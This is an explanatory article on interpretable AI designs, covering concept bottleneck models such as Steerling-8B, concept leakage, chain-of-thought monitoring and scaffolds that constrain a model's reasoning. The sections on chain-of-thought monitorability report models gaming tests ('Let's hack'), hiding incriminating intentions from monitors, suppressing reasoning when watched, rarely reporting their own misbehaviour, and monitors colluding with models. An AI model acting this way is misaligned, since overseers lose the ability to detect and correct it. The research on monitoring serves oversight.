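Debole and colleagues propose asking experts to label the concepts in a small sample of pictures, then spreading those labels to similar pictures. They use the vision-language model only to decide which pictures are similar, because they found its overall map of the pictures more trustworthy than its individual answers. An expert's label influences a picture at distance r on that map in proportion to exp(−r²/2ρ²), where ρ sets how far the influence reaches. The method (a Gaussian process) also estimates its uncertainty, which helps choose which concepts the experts should label next. With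 labels for as little as 1% of the data, it predicted concepts more accurately than designs that relied on the vision-language model alone.

### Letting a language model read the concepts

Users of these models can change a concept's value, but they can't add a concept the designer left out. He et al. get around this by giving the concepts to a language model as words. An ordinary concept bottleneck estimates the concept values and produces a shortlist of species. Software keeps the names of concepts that score above 0.5, and Llama 3 uses those names and some worked examples to choose from the shortlist.

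One example shows a crested auklet, a small black seabird. The concepts wrongly include a black eye and a black bill, and the system answers "rhinoceros auklet". If the user types that the eye is white and the bill orange-red, the answer changes to the right species. The user can also correct the answer by mentioning a forward-curling feather on the bird's head, which was not in the concept list. The system identified 81.5% of the birds, close to the ordinary network's 82.5%.

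But the predictor is now an opaque network with billions of weights. The birdwatcher can no longer calculate the effect of a correction beforehand, as she could with the weighted sum, so she has to make the correction and see how the prediction changes. The system writes an analysis with its answer, but that analysis is a chain of thought and needs testing like any other.

In a related design, the network describes the picture in a caption, and a text classifier predicts the class from that caption. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong. Adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points, such as from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flowers. But the researchers took the concept from a list for the correct class. A user who doesn't already know the flower would have to pick out the telling feature herself,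 so she should expect a smaller gain.

### From classifying text to writing it

CB-LLM, as He and colleagues describe it, turns a standard language model into a concept bottleneck for classifying text. ChatGPT defined the concepts, which for sorting news stories covered world, sport, business and technology news. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs object that such lists, though good, are much too narrow for a model that has to write about any subject. A general language model needs tens of thousands of concepts, labels for them throughout its training text, and some way to handle whatever the list leaves out.

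Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs described in August 2026, is an attempt to supply all three. It has about eight billion parameters (the numbers set during training). It writes by filling in masked words in blocks of 64 tokens, instead of strictly one after another.

The company built its concept list from a sample of 6.6 million documents, which it cut into 44 million short chunks. A language model tagged each chunk with its subject, purpose, tone and so on, which produced 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and threw out incoherent groups. A language model named the remaining groups and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, including some extra labels for things like tone.

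Guide Labs then trained a small network to assign these concepts and ran it over about 11 billion chunks of text. Steerling-8B learned from this network's labels. On a relevance scale from 1 to 5, a language-model judge gave them an average of 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts that came directly from the tags.

A language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless group, so Madsen and colleagues also gave nine annotators the most characteristic words for each of 100 concepts, without the name. They measured how characteristic a word is by its lift, its frequency in chunks with the concept divided by its frequency overall. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent list in 17%.

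In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The naming seems good, although a fair number of the concepts may be muddled. The study tested names against words in the training text, not against what the numbers inside Steerling-8B represent.

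### Splitting a score exactly

Steerling-8B's concept module sits just before the final step that scores every token, and rewrites the hidden state h as a sum:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the 33,732 concepts on the list, which Madsen and colleagues call known concepts. Each has a fixed direction and an activation between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of the directions, each weighted by its activation. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further concepts that the model discovers during training. The residual, ε, is what remains. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at a time.

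The final step is linear, so each output score splits in the same way. A concept's contribution is its activation multiplied by how strongly its direction favours the token in question. Suppose the model is completing "The striker scored a ..." and gives the word "goal" a score of 5.5:

| Part | Activation | Effect on "goal" at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (known) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
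| Match reporting (known) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A discovered concept | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 |

If an engineer sets "football" to zero and leaves the other parts alone, the score falls by exactly 3.6, to 1.9.

This exactness is guaranteed whatever the concepts are, because the program calculates ε by subtracting the other two parts from h. Unless someone edits a concept, the module passes on the same hidden state it received.

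It is the training that has to tie the concepts to their names and keep the residual small. A concept loss compares the activations with the labels, which say only that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk. The model therefore has to combine its activations for single tokens into one probability for the chunk:

P(concept appears) = 1 − Π(1 − activation at each token)

Three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give a combined value of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. Training can increase this value by raising the activation at any one of the tokens, so the model can learn where in the chunk the concept belongs.

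For part of the training, the program also replaces the model's known concepts with the correct ones, which discourages the model from encoding extra information in them. In small trial runs, phasing out this replacement early made no difference to capability, but the words that a concept promoted matched its name much less well (about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7). Two further losses push the discovered concepts to represent what the known ones miss and to overlap with them as little as possible. The program also randomly deletes some of the residual so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

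### How much the named concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a prediction by adding up the sizes of the three parts of the score, ignoring plus and minus signs:

share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

The average was 87.6% before the final round of training, which taught the model to follow instructions, and 89.3% after it. The residual therefore carries about 11–12% of the total.

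That figure combines the known and discovered concepts, and Guide Labs gives no separate figure for each. In the "goal" example, the known concepts contribute 4.0, the discovered one 0.9 and the residual 0.6, so the share is 89%. If the known and discovered contributions were swapped, the share would still be 89%, but the labels people can check would explain very little.

The known concepts were named before training, and the model learned to match them, but someone has to work out what the discovered concepts mean and name them afterwards, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The contributions of both kinds are equally exact.

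Ignoring the signs of the contributions can also hide the residual's importance. Suppose the known concepts add 3 to the score, the discovered ones subtract 2.4, and the residual adds 0.6. The residual is only 10% of the total when signs are ignored, but it equals half of the final score of 1.2.

Guide Labs once planned to do without a residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), a post from December 2025, described a stricter module that passed on only the known and discovered parts. It reported that models with and without this module had almost the same accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper's trial runs, which used a backbone (the network without the module) of 1.5 billion parameters. In those runs, removing the residual cut the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, from about 36% to 31%,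 where guessing gives 25%. The company kept the residual because a model without one was noticeably worse, so Steerling-8B can bypass its named concepts.

### Steering by concept

A user can also push Steerling-8B towards a concept without mentioning it in the prompt. The program adds the concept's direction to the hidden states in the later layers, scaled so that its largest effect on any single token is the same for every concept. This control is less precise than editing one term of the sum, because the remaining layers process the change before it reaches the concept module, so its effect on the text has to be measured rather than calculated.

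Suppressing a concept takes more care. Subtracting its direction lowers the scores of words associated with it, but also raises the scores of words that point in the opposite direction. When the researchers tried to suppress "academic and commercial publishing" this way, they boosted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They solve this by changing only the scores of the associated words.

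At first, steering did not work well. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however hard the researchers pushed, because the model had never met such a push in training. They added four short training phases in which the program inserted a concept and rewarded the model for expressing it. Madsen and colleagues then had a language model score texts for 72 concepts, from 0 to 2:

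| Method | Concept present | Quality of text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brings out the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but it makes the writing worse, and overall the two methods are about equal. Guide Labs did not report how well prompting worked after the extra training. Steering might still be better where a prompt is unreliable, for instance if an operator wants to suppress a topic that users keep asking for.

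### The cost in parameters and training

The concept module takes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. In the smallest model Guide Labs trained, which has a backbone of about 10 million parameters, it takes up 89%. The share falls because the module grows in proportion to the width of the network (the length of its hidden states), while each layer of the backbone grows with the square of the width. Madsen and colleagues expect the share to drop below 1% in the largest models.

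This assumes the list of concepts stays the same, but the company hopes to expand it to millions. The module stores two lists of 4,096 numbers for every known concept, so a million known concepts would need 8.2 billion parameters, as many as all of Steerling-8B. The company already uses a compressed format for the discovered concepts, which stores their directions in about a fifteenth of the space. In a trial run, this format also cut the concepts' share of predictions from about 90% to 80%.

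To find out whether the module makes a model worse as it grows, the researchers trained models with and without it, both ordinary next-token models and ones that fill in masked text like Steerling-8B. For each of four compute budgets they tried several model sizes and estimated the lowest loss (prediction error) that the budget could buy. They then fitted a curve of the form

lowest loss = a × (compute)^α

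A more negative exponent α means that extra compute helps more.

| Type of model | α without module | α with module | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% without, 14.9% with |
| Masked-text | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% without, 15.3% with |

Madsen and colleagues describe the difference as a small, fixed offset in the exponents for each type of model, and conclude that the penalty does not grow with scale. They think the smallest models did badly because the module took up so much of them, which makes the later improvement look steeper than it is. They therefore don't accept the literal implication of the exponents, which is that models with the module would overtake the others. The results show no sign of a growing penalty, but they are weak evidence that the penalty is constant.

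The compute budgets the paper lists for models with the module also differ by a factor of only 31, although it describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of those budgets. Its loss was 2.72, compared with the 2.61 predicted by a more flexible curve fitted to the small models, so the design did not fail at the larger size. But Guide Labs did not train a version of Steerling-8B without the module, which would have directly measured how much the module increased the loss.

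Measures of readability mostly improved with scale. Models trained with more compute detected the known concepts better, used the residual less and promoted words that better fitted the concepts' names. These trends were noisy, and compute explained between half and three-quarters of the variation. The overlap between known and discovered concepts also fell as models grew, but in Steerling-8B it rose during instruction training, from 1.55 to 2.86 on the company's measure.

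### Against models with more compute

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics with those of six open models of similar size. The six models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B.

| Model | Average | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
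| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling-8B's average score is about 11% below the average of the other six models. It beats two of them and trails the best by nearly 16 points. LLaDA is probably the fairest comparison, because it also fills in masked text, and it scores about 10 points higher than Steerling-8B. The gap widens after instruction training. On a different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6, while five comparable models averaged 45.4.

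It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the concept module. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute, and Madsen and colleagues also found mistakes in their main training run that were unrelated to concepts. The training text contained little mathematics or code, and in the second half of the run the program masked so much of the text that the model's MMLU score fell. A shorter second run on better data raised that score from 29.8% to 46.4%, and GSM8K from 14.0% to 44.4%. More training of this kind might close more of the gap. Even so, the other models in the table date from 2023 to 2025 and are all far behind the best models of late 2026.

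## The case for language models that decide from written rationales

Guide Labs had to compile a list of concepts and train a new model around it, whereas most leading language models already write readable reasoning before they answer. The case for relying on this text starts from the claim that the models need it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that hard tasks push a model's reasoning into its chain of thought, where people and other programs can read it. They include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

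A model can still write one reason and base its answer on another. Some designers therefore add a scaffold that restricts the input to the deciding step, or have a fixed rule make the decision instead of the model.

### Why hard tasks need written steps

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer. Information in a Transformer passes from each layer to the next and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text. Once the model has written a token, the token goes into the first layer and the model can build on it. The chain of thought therefore works like the notes someone makes during a long calculation.

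Suppose a model with 40 layers has to work out what a computer program prints after 200 steps. Each step depends on the one before and takes the model at least one layer, so the model can get through at most 40 steps before it runs out of layers. It can then write down the program's variables and start again from the first layer. To reach the answer, it has to write down intermediate results at least four times.

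This shows that the text must contain something the model uses, but the model could in principle write in a private code. Korbak and colleagues think a private code is unlikely by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. They combine the two points into the "externalized reasoning property": on difficult enough tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it.

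Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't have to. This habit has already exposed misbehaviour, since models about to exploit a flaw in a test have written things like "Let's hack". But the habit is easier to lose than written reasoning that a task requires. A developer who rewards shorter chains of thought might train it away, and a model that detects monitoring might suppress it.

Korbak and colleagues point out that developers train reasoning models mostly by rewarding the final result, without grading the chain of thought directly. The chain can therefore contain incriminating intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. If developers began to reward chains that look harmless, the model might produce them and still behave as badly as before.

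### What it costs to read them

The monitor is usually another language model, prompted to look for problems. If it flags something suspicious, the system can block the response, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person. None of this requires access to hidden states or a sparse autoencoder. The quality of the text is also easy to check: *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to score a chain of thought's legibility and its coverage of the reasoning behind the answer.

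Monitoring takes more work when an agent runs for hours. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, note that monitors may have to process millions of tokens, usually after the task is over, when the harm may already have happened. The researchers tested whether models would report themselves instead. They gave four models a tool for alerting a monitor and set them tasks designed to tempt them to misbehave, for example by including a hint that looked like a leaked answer. When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the cases that warranted it. Requiring or rewarding reports produced many more, but none concerned the most serious misbehaviour, so an overseer still has to read the reasoning.

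### How far a model can get without writing

The argument from necessity depends on how much a model can work out between one written token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable step. Length is counted in very small operations with at most two inputs each, and operations that can happen at the same time count as one. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums can be added together. Adding n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n.

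For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, they calculate that

depth ≤ 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. The limit is 4,450 for a text of 1,024 tokens and only 4,490 for one of 32,768. These are operations such as a single multiplication, so 4,490 of them amount to far fewer steps of reasoning. The important point is that a longer text hardly increases the amount of unwritten serial work the model can do.

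Other designs don't have this limit. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so the depth of its computation can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Some experimental models feed their last hidden state back into the first layer instead of a written word. If nobody can read those states, a whole chain of thought becomes a single opaque computation.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a related measure that is stricter about what counts as readable. They found that depth has grown slowly in recent open-weight models, mostly in line with the number of layers. Developers can calculate the measure before training a model, so they could check whether a new design weakens the argument.

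Even a model with low depth can do some harmful reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the harmful part in its hidden states. Some harmful acts also need very little reasoning. For example, an agent with access to a company's payment system doesn't need a long plan to send money to the wrong account.

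### When the model ignores its own checklist

Developers often ask a model to fill in a checklist before it decides, hoping that people can correct the decision by correcting the checklist. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Chain*, using tasks where the right decision follows from the checklist by a fixed rule. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer by judging six to eight statements true or false, and the grade is the sum of the points for the true ones. If the model awards two points for a correct explanation and a teacher changes that entry to false, the grade should fall by two.

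The researchers made edits of this kind for 12 open-weight models on four tasks and asked each model to decide again, with the original input still in view. On three of the tasks, the share of cases in which a model's decision matched its checklist both before and after the edit was, on average, about 20 percentage points lower than the share in which it matched before the edit. Telling the models to treat the checklist as the ultimate truth helped in some cases and hurt in others.

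The largest model did worst at following edits to its written steps on a task about computer code. It wrote out the values of a program's variables step by step and then gave the output. Its answers matched its own steps 74% of the time, but matched both before and after an edit only 16% of the time. The programs had 3 to 15 steps, which a strong model can probably work through without notes. This fits the argument from necessity, because a model can most easily ignore written steps it doesn't need.

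Somov and colleagues then had the models pass the checklist to a small program that applied the rule. In most cases the gap fell below three percentage points. The remaining failures came from models that copied the edited checklist incorrectly, which only the smallest models did often. If ordinary software did the copying instead, the decision would always be based on the edited checklist.

### Answering the parts separately

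Most questions don't come with a rule that turns a checklist into an answer, but a scaffold can still limit the information available to a model at each step. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) does this by splitting questions into parts. Asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore, a model first writes two simpler questions about when each band formed. The scaffold puts each of these to the model in a separate context that contains nothing else from the conversation. The model answers 1996 and 2004. In the last step, it reads both answers together with the original question and answers yes.

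If the user had added that she thinks the answer is no, the model would not see her opinion when it gives a date for The Shins, unless the simpler question repeated it. But it would see her opinion when it splits the question and when it gives the final answer, so it could still ask slanted questions or disregard the dates.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes and answers the simpler questions in one context. They tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

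| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a mistake was inserted | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Simpler questions, one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Simpler questions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing simpler questions made the final answer depend much more on the text, but it didn't reduce the influence of the user's opinion. Keeping that opinion out required separate contexts, which lowered accuracy by about four points, partly because the model sometimes wrote a question that made no sense on its own, such as one that referred to "the band" without naming it.

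### Choosing facts and drawing conclusions

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, separate the steps more strictly. Their system starts with a question and a list of numbered statements. One of their examples asks how best to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and the statements include these:

1. A runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
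2. Airports have runways for airplanes.
3. As the number of pathways increases, congestion usually decreases.

A selection model receives the question and outputs only statement numbers, here 1 and 2. Software looks up those statements and passes them, without the question, to an inference model. The inference model infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, and the system adds this to the list of statements. In the next round, the selection model picks the new statement and number 3, and the inference model infers that more runways usually mean less congestion.

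After each round, another model decides whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, that model chooses the option closest to the conclusion, this time without seeing the question. If the rounds run out first, the system answers "Unknown".

The selection model can reply only with numbers, so it can't invent a fact. The inference model isn't given the question, so it can't work backwards from a preferred answer. When Creswell and Shanahan replaced the statements in a test of school science questions with ones from an unrelated problem, their system's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. The accuracy of a model that was given the question and wrote both a proof and an answer fell from 64.6% to 30.0%, so it was often relying on its training instead of the statements.

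The selection model is given the question, however, so it could select only the facts that favour one answer. The inference model may also produce a conclusion that doesn't follow, especially when given two unrelated statements. Creswell and Shanahan say they cannot guarantee every step is logically correct. Their system also needs someone to supply the statements, which rules out most everyday questions.

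### Deciding from a description

The image classifier in *Caption Bottleneck Models* applies the same idea to pictures. A vision-language model writes several captions for each picture, usually five, and software replaces any class name in them with a phrase such as "the object". A text classifier then names the class from these captions alone, so it can't use any detail they leave out.

The captioning model is also trained separately from the classifier and never on the classifier's errors, so training can't teach it to hide extra information in the captions, as joint training can in a concept bottleneck model. The paper calls the design leakage-free for these reasons.

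That seems too strong. A captioning model that recognises the robin in the shade may write "red breast" because robins have one, although the breast looks grey in the photograph. Deleting the word "robin" leaves this error in the caption. The classifier would then get the right answer from a false description, and a reader would be misled about what the picture shows. The classifier is also an opaque network, so a reader can see all of its input but not how much each phrase affected its answer.

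### Letting a rule weigh the arguments

Argumentative language models make the final decision with a fixed formula instead of an opaque network. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model write an argument for a claim and an argument against it. In response to a second prompt, the model scores each argument from 0 to 1 for how valid and relevant it is. The formula, called DF-QuAD, uses these scores to compute a score for the claim, and the system calls the claim true if its score is above 0.5.

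The claim starts with a base score b, which is 0.5 if the system takes no side in advance. If the support s is at least as strong as the attack a, the formula moves the score towards 1:

score = b + (1 − b)(s − a)

If the attack is stronger, the score moves towards 0:

score = b − b(a − s)

Take one of the paper's examples, the claim that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. The argument in favour is that milk is a traditional remedy, and the argument against is that no scientific studies have confirmed that it works. Suppose the model scores these at 0.8 and 0.4. The claim's score is

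0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7

and the system calls it true.

A user who thinks tradition is poor evidence can lower the supporting argument's strength from 0.8 to 0.3. The attack is now stronger by 0.1, so the claim's score becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and the verdict changes to false. She could instead keep the 0.8 and add a counterargument to the supporting argument, such as that many traditional remedies do not work. If the counterargument has a strength of 0.9, the formula first reduces the supporting argument's strength to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The claim's score is then 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.08) = 0.34.

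When several arguments are on the same side, the formula combines their strengths v₁, v₂ and so on into

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) …

A second attack of 0.6 on the original claim would raise the total attack from 0.4 to 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. This is still slightly less than the support of 0.8, so the claim would survive with a score of 0.52.

Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening or adding an argument for a claim can't lower the claim's score, and that strengthening or adding one against it can't raise the score. A user who corrects an ordinary chatbot has no such guarantee. Even with this guarantee, a correction may leave the score unchanged. For example, if one supporting argument already has a strength of 1, further support makes no difference.

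### Where the scores come from

A user can inspect the formula, but the 0.8 and the 0.4 come from the language model. She can work out exactly what follows from the model's rating of 0.8 for the traditional remedy, but not why it chose 0.8 over 0.3. Nothing prevents the model from judging the claim first and then scoring the arguments to fit.

In one version of the system, the model estimates the base score itself instead of starting at 0.5, so its own view of the claim can directly affect the result. Suppose it gives the claim a base score of 0.9, then scores the support at 0.3 and the attack at 0.7. The result is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54, so the system classifies the claim as true even though the attack scored higher than the support.

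This version was also more accurate. Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on three sets of claims, and an eighth, GPT-4o, on the medical claims only. With one argument on each side, the estimated base score did better than the neutral one in 21 of the 22 comparisons. GPT-4o judged 83% of the medical claims correctly with an estimated base score and 74% with a neutral one, compared with 85% when it answered true or false directly. Much of the system's accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's unexplained opinion of the claim rather than from the arguments people can inspect.

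Corrections also apply to only one case at a time, so after a doctor corrects a bad argument about one patient, the model may repeat it for the next. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* by building a general set of arguments for each treatment option, which the system applies to individual patients. A correction to the shared set carries over to later cases. They tried the method on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

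*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public website where anyone can try the original approach. The site shows the arguments in a diagram, lets users challenge them, and can draw on trusted outside sources as well as the model's memory.

### Five conditions for monitoring

Most language models in use today have no scaffold of this kind, and overseers read their free chains of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions that this monitoring depends on and proposes what developers should disclose about each.

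| Condition | How it can fail | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | The model reasons in its hidden states | Access to raw chains and design details for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | The text drifts into a private shorthand | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the actual computation | The model justifies an answer it had already reached, or hides information in its choice of words | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
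| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes it |
| Reading the chain helps more than watching actions alone | The chain adds little to what the actions reveal | The difference in detection with and without the chain |

Davies and Bearman describe the conditions as links in a chain, because a failure in one undermines all the later ones. For example, a faithful chain of thought is no use to a monitor that can't read it. When several measures get worse together, the earliest failed condition shows where monitoring first failed.

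Scaffolds mainly help with the third condition. If software applies a fixed rule to a checklist or a set of scored arguments, the checklist or arguments determine the decision, regardless of what the model was computing when it wrote them. The other conditions still matter because a monitor can miss a bad argument in a diagram as easily as in a paragraph.

Davies and Bearman also checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported the last item in the table and only partly reported the other four. The companies use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their models. Disclosure may not be enough to preserve monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while reporting that its chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models.

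## Whether the reason shown is the reason that decides

The last step of most inspectable designs passes the prediction test, because editing the robot's beliefs, the planner's goal or a concept's value changes the decision as expected. Somov and colleagues found that written reasons are less dependable when the model itself makes the decision.

The number labelled "red breast" may pass the test by affecting the answer exactly as predicted, but still depend on more than the colour of the breast. If so, the reason shown is only part of the reason the model used.

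### What a value of 0.73 can carry

Whether a bird has a red breast is a yes-or-no question, but most concept bottleneck models pass the predictor a number between 0 and 1, and the predictor can treat 0.73 differently from 0.97. Suppose an encoder gives robins about 0.73 for "red breast" and bullfinches about 0.97. Both values round to yes, so the encoder's concept accuracy is perfect. But the predictor can tell the two species apart by checking whether the value is above 0.85. It couldn't do this with the true yes-or-no label, because both birds have red breasts.

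A birdwatcher looks at a robin, sees that its breast is red, and raises the model's score for "red breast" from 0.73 to 1. The model then changes its answer from robin to bullfinch. Her correction was accurate, but it made the prediction wrong because the original score also carried information about the species, a problem called concept leakage.

Leakage can occur even when the encoder is never trained on the final task, so it can't be due only to joint training, which rewards the encoder for anything that improves the final answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained an encoder to say whether each remaining image was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The right answer was always no. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor to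 tell from its two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept values are useless for this, so the predictor should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

The encoder's output depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. The "is a 4" output correlated at −0.72 with a picture's position along the direction in which the pictures vary most. A model given only that position could classify the digits as odd or even with 86% accuracy.

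Leakage gets worse when the list lacks a concept the task needs. In another experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two agree, they settle the answer. When they differ, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A network given their true values scored 0.875 on AUC, the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The jointly trained concept model scored 0.999, so its two concept values must also have carried information about the third fact. Adding an unnamed slot for the missing fact did not help, because the fact didn't reliably end up there.

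Rounding every value to yes or no removes the difference between 0.73 and 0.97, but this only partly solves the problem. The predictor can still use each yes or no as information about which side of some boundary a picture falls on. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a surprising amount of information about the picture.

Someone who uses a model as evidence about the world can draw the wrong conclusion from it. If the model's value for "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease, a doctor might conclude that tremors themselves strongly predict it. But some of the value's predictive power may come from other information in the sensor data.

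### A penalty for extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. Standard training rewards a model when each concept can be predicted from its own number, but does not penalize other information in that number. In the worst case, a single number could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

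Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the penalty. For yes-or-no concepts, training in effect minimises

task loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the raw score for concept j, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The settings β and γ fix the weight of each part. In raw scores, the robin's 0.73 is about 1 and the bullfinch's 0.97 is about 3.5. The penalty on the robin is (1 − 3)², or 4, while the bullfinch's is only about 0.25. Training pulls both towards 3, where the predictor can no longer tell them apart. Random noise added to the scores helps to hide any small difference that remains.

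To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose facts missing from the concept list, such as an object's horizontal position. They then estimated how much the model's values reduced uncertainty about those facts, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The task was to name an object's shape in one set of pictures and a bird's species in another.

| Model | Leakage, objects | Accuracy, objects | Leakage, birds | Accuracy, birds |
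|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The object concepts contain little information about shape, and a model confined to them is right only a quarter of the time. Most of the standard model's 99.9% accuracy must therefore have come from information outside the named concepts. The bird concepts are much more informative, so confining the model to them lowers accuracy by only a few points. Concept accuracy on the birds hardly changed (96.3% for the standard model and 95.8% with the strong penalty), so it would not have revealed the difference between the models.

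The standard model's values also leaked information irrelevant to the answer, removing 7.4% of the uncertainty about the object's vertical position. For all three minimal models, this figure was zero. The minimal models also responded better to corrections, and those with weak and medium penalties improved the most. The standard model's errors could rise as users corrected more concepts.

### Is some leakage worth having?

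*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) agrees that leakage can do harm but argues that trying to eliminate it is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. With a list of 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid with 500 extra unnamed neurons identified 73.3%. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well.

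The proposal is to allow "benign" leakage, which must meet two conditions. The model must contain whatever information the task needs beyond the named concepts, and whatever a concept contributes to the answer must be in the part that a user changes when she corrects that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds another training loss, which measures the error in the answer after software has set every concept to its true value. Large hybrids hardly responded to corrections when trained without this loss, but responded well and remained accurate when trained with it.

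Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the hybrid used the concepts the same way a leak-free model does, by comparing the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five. Two leak-free models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model.

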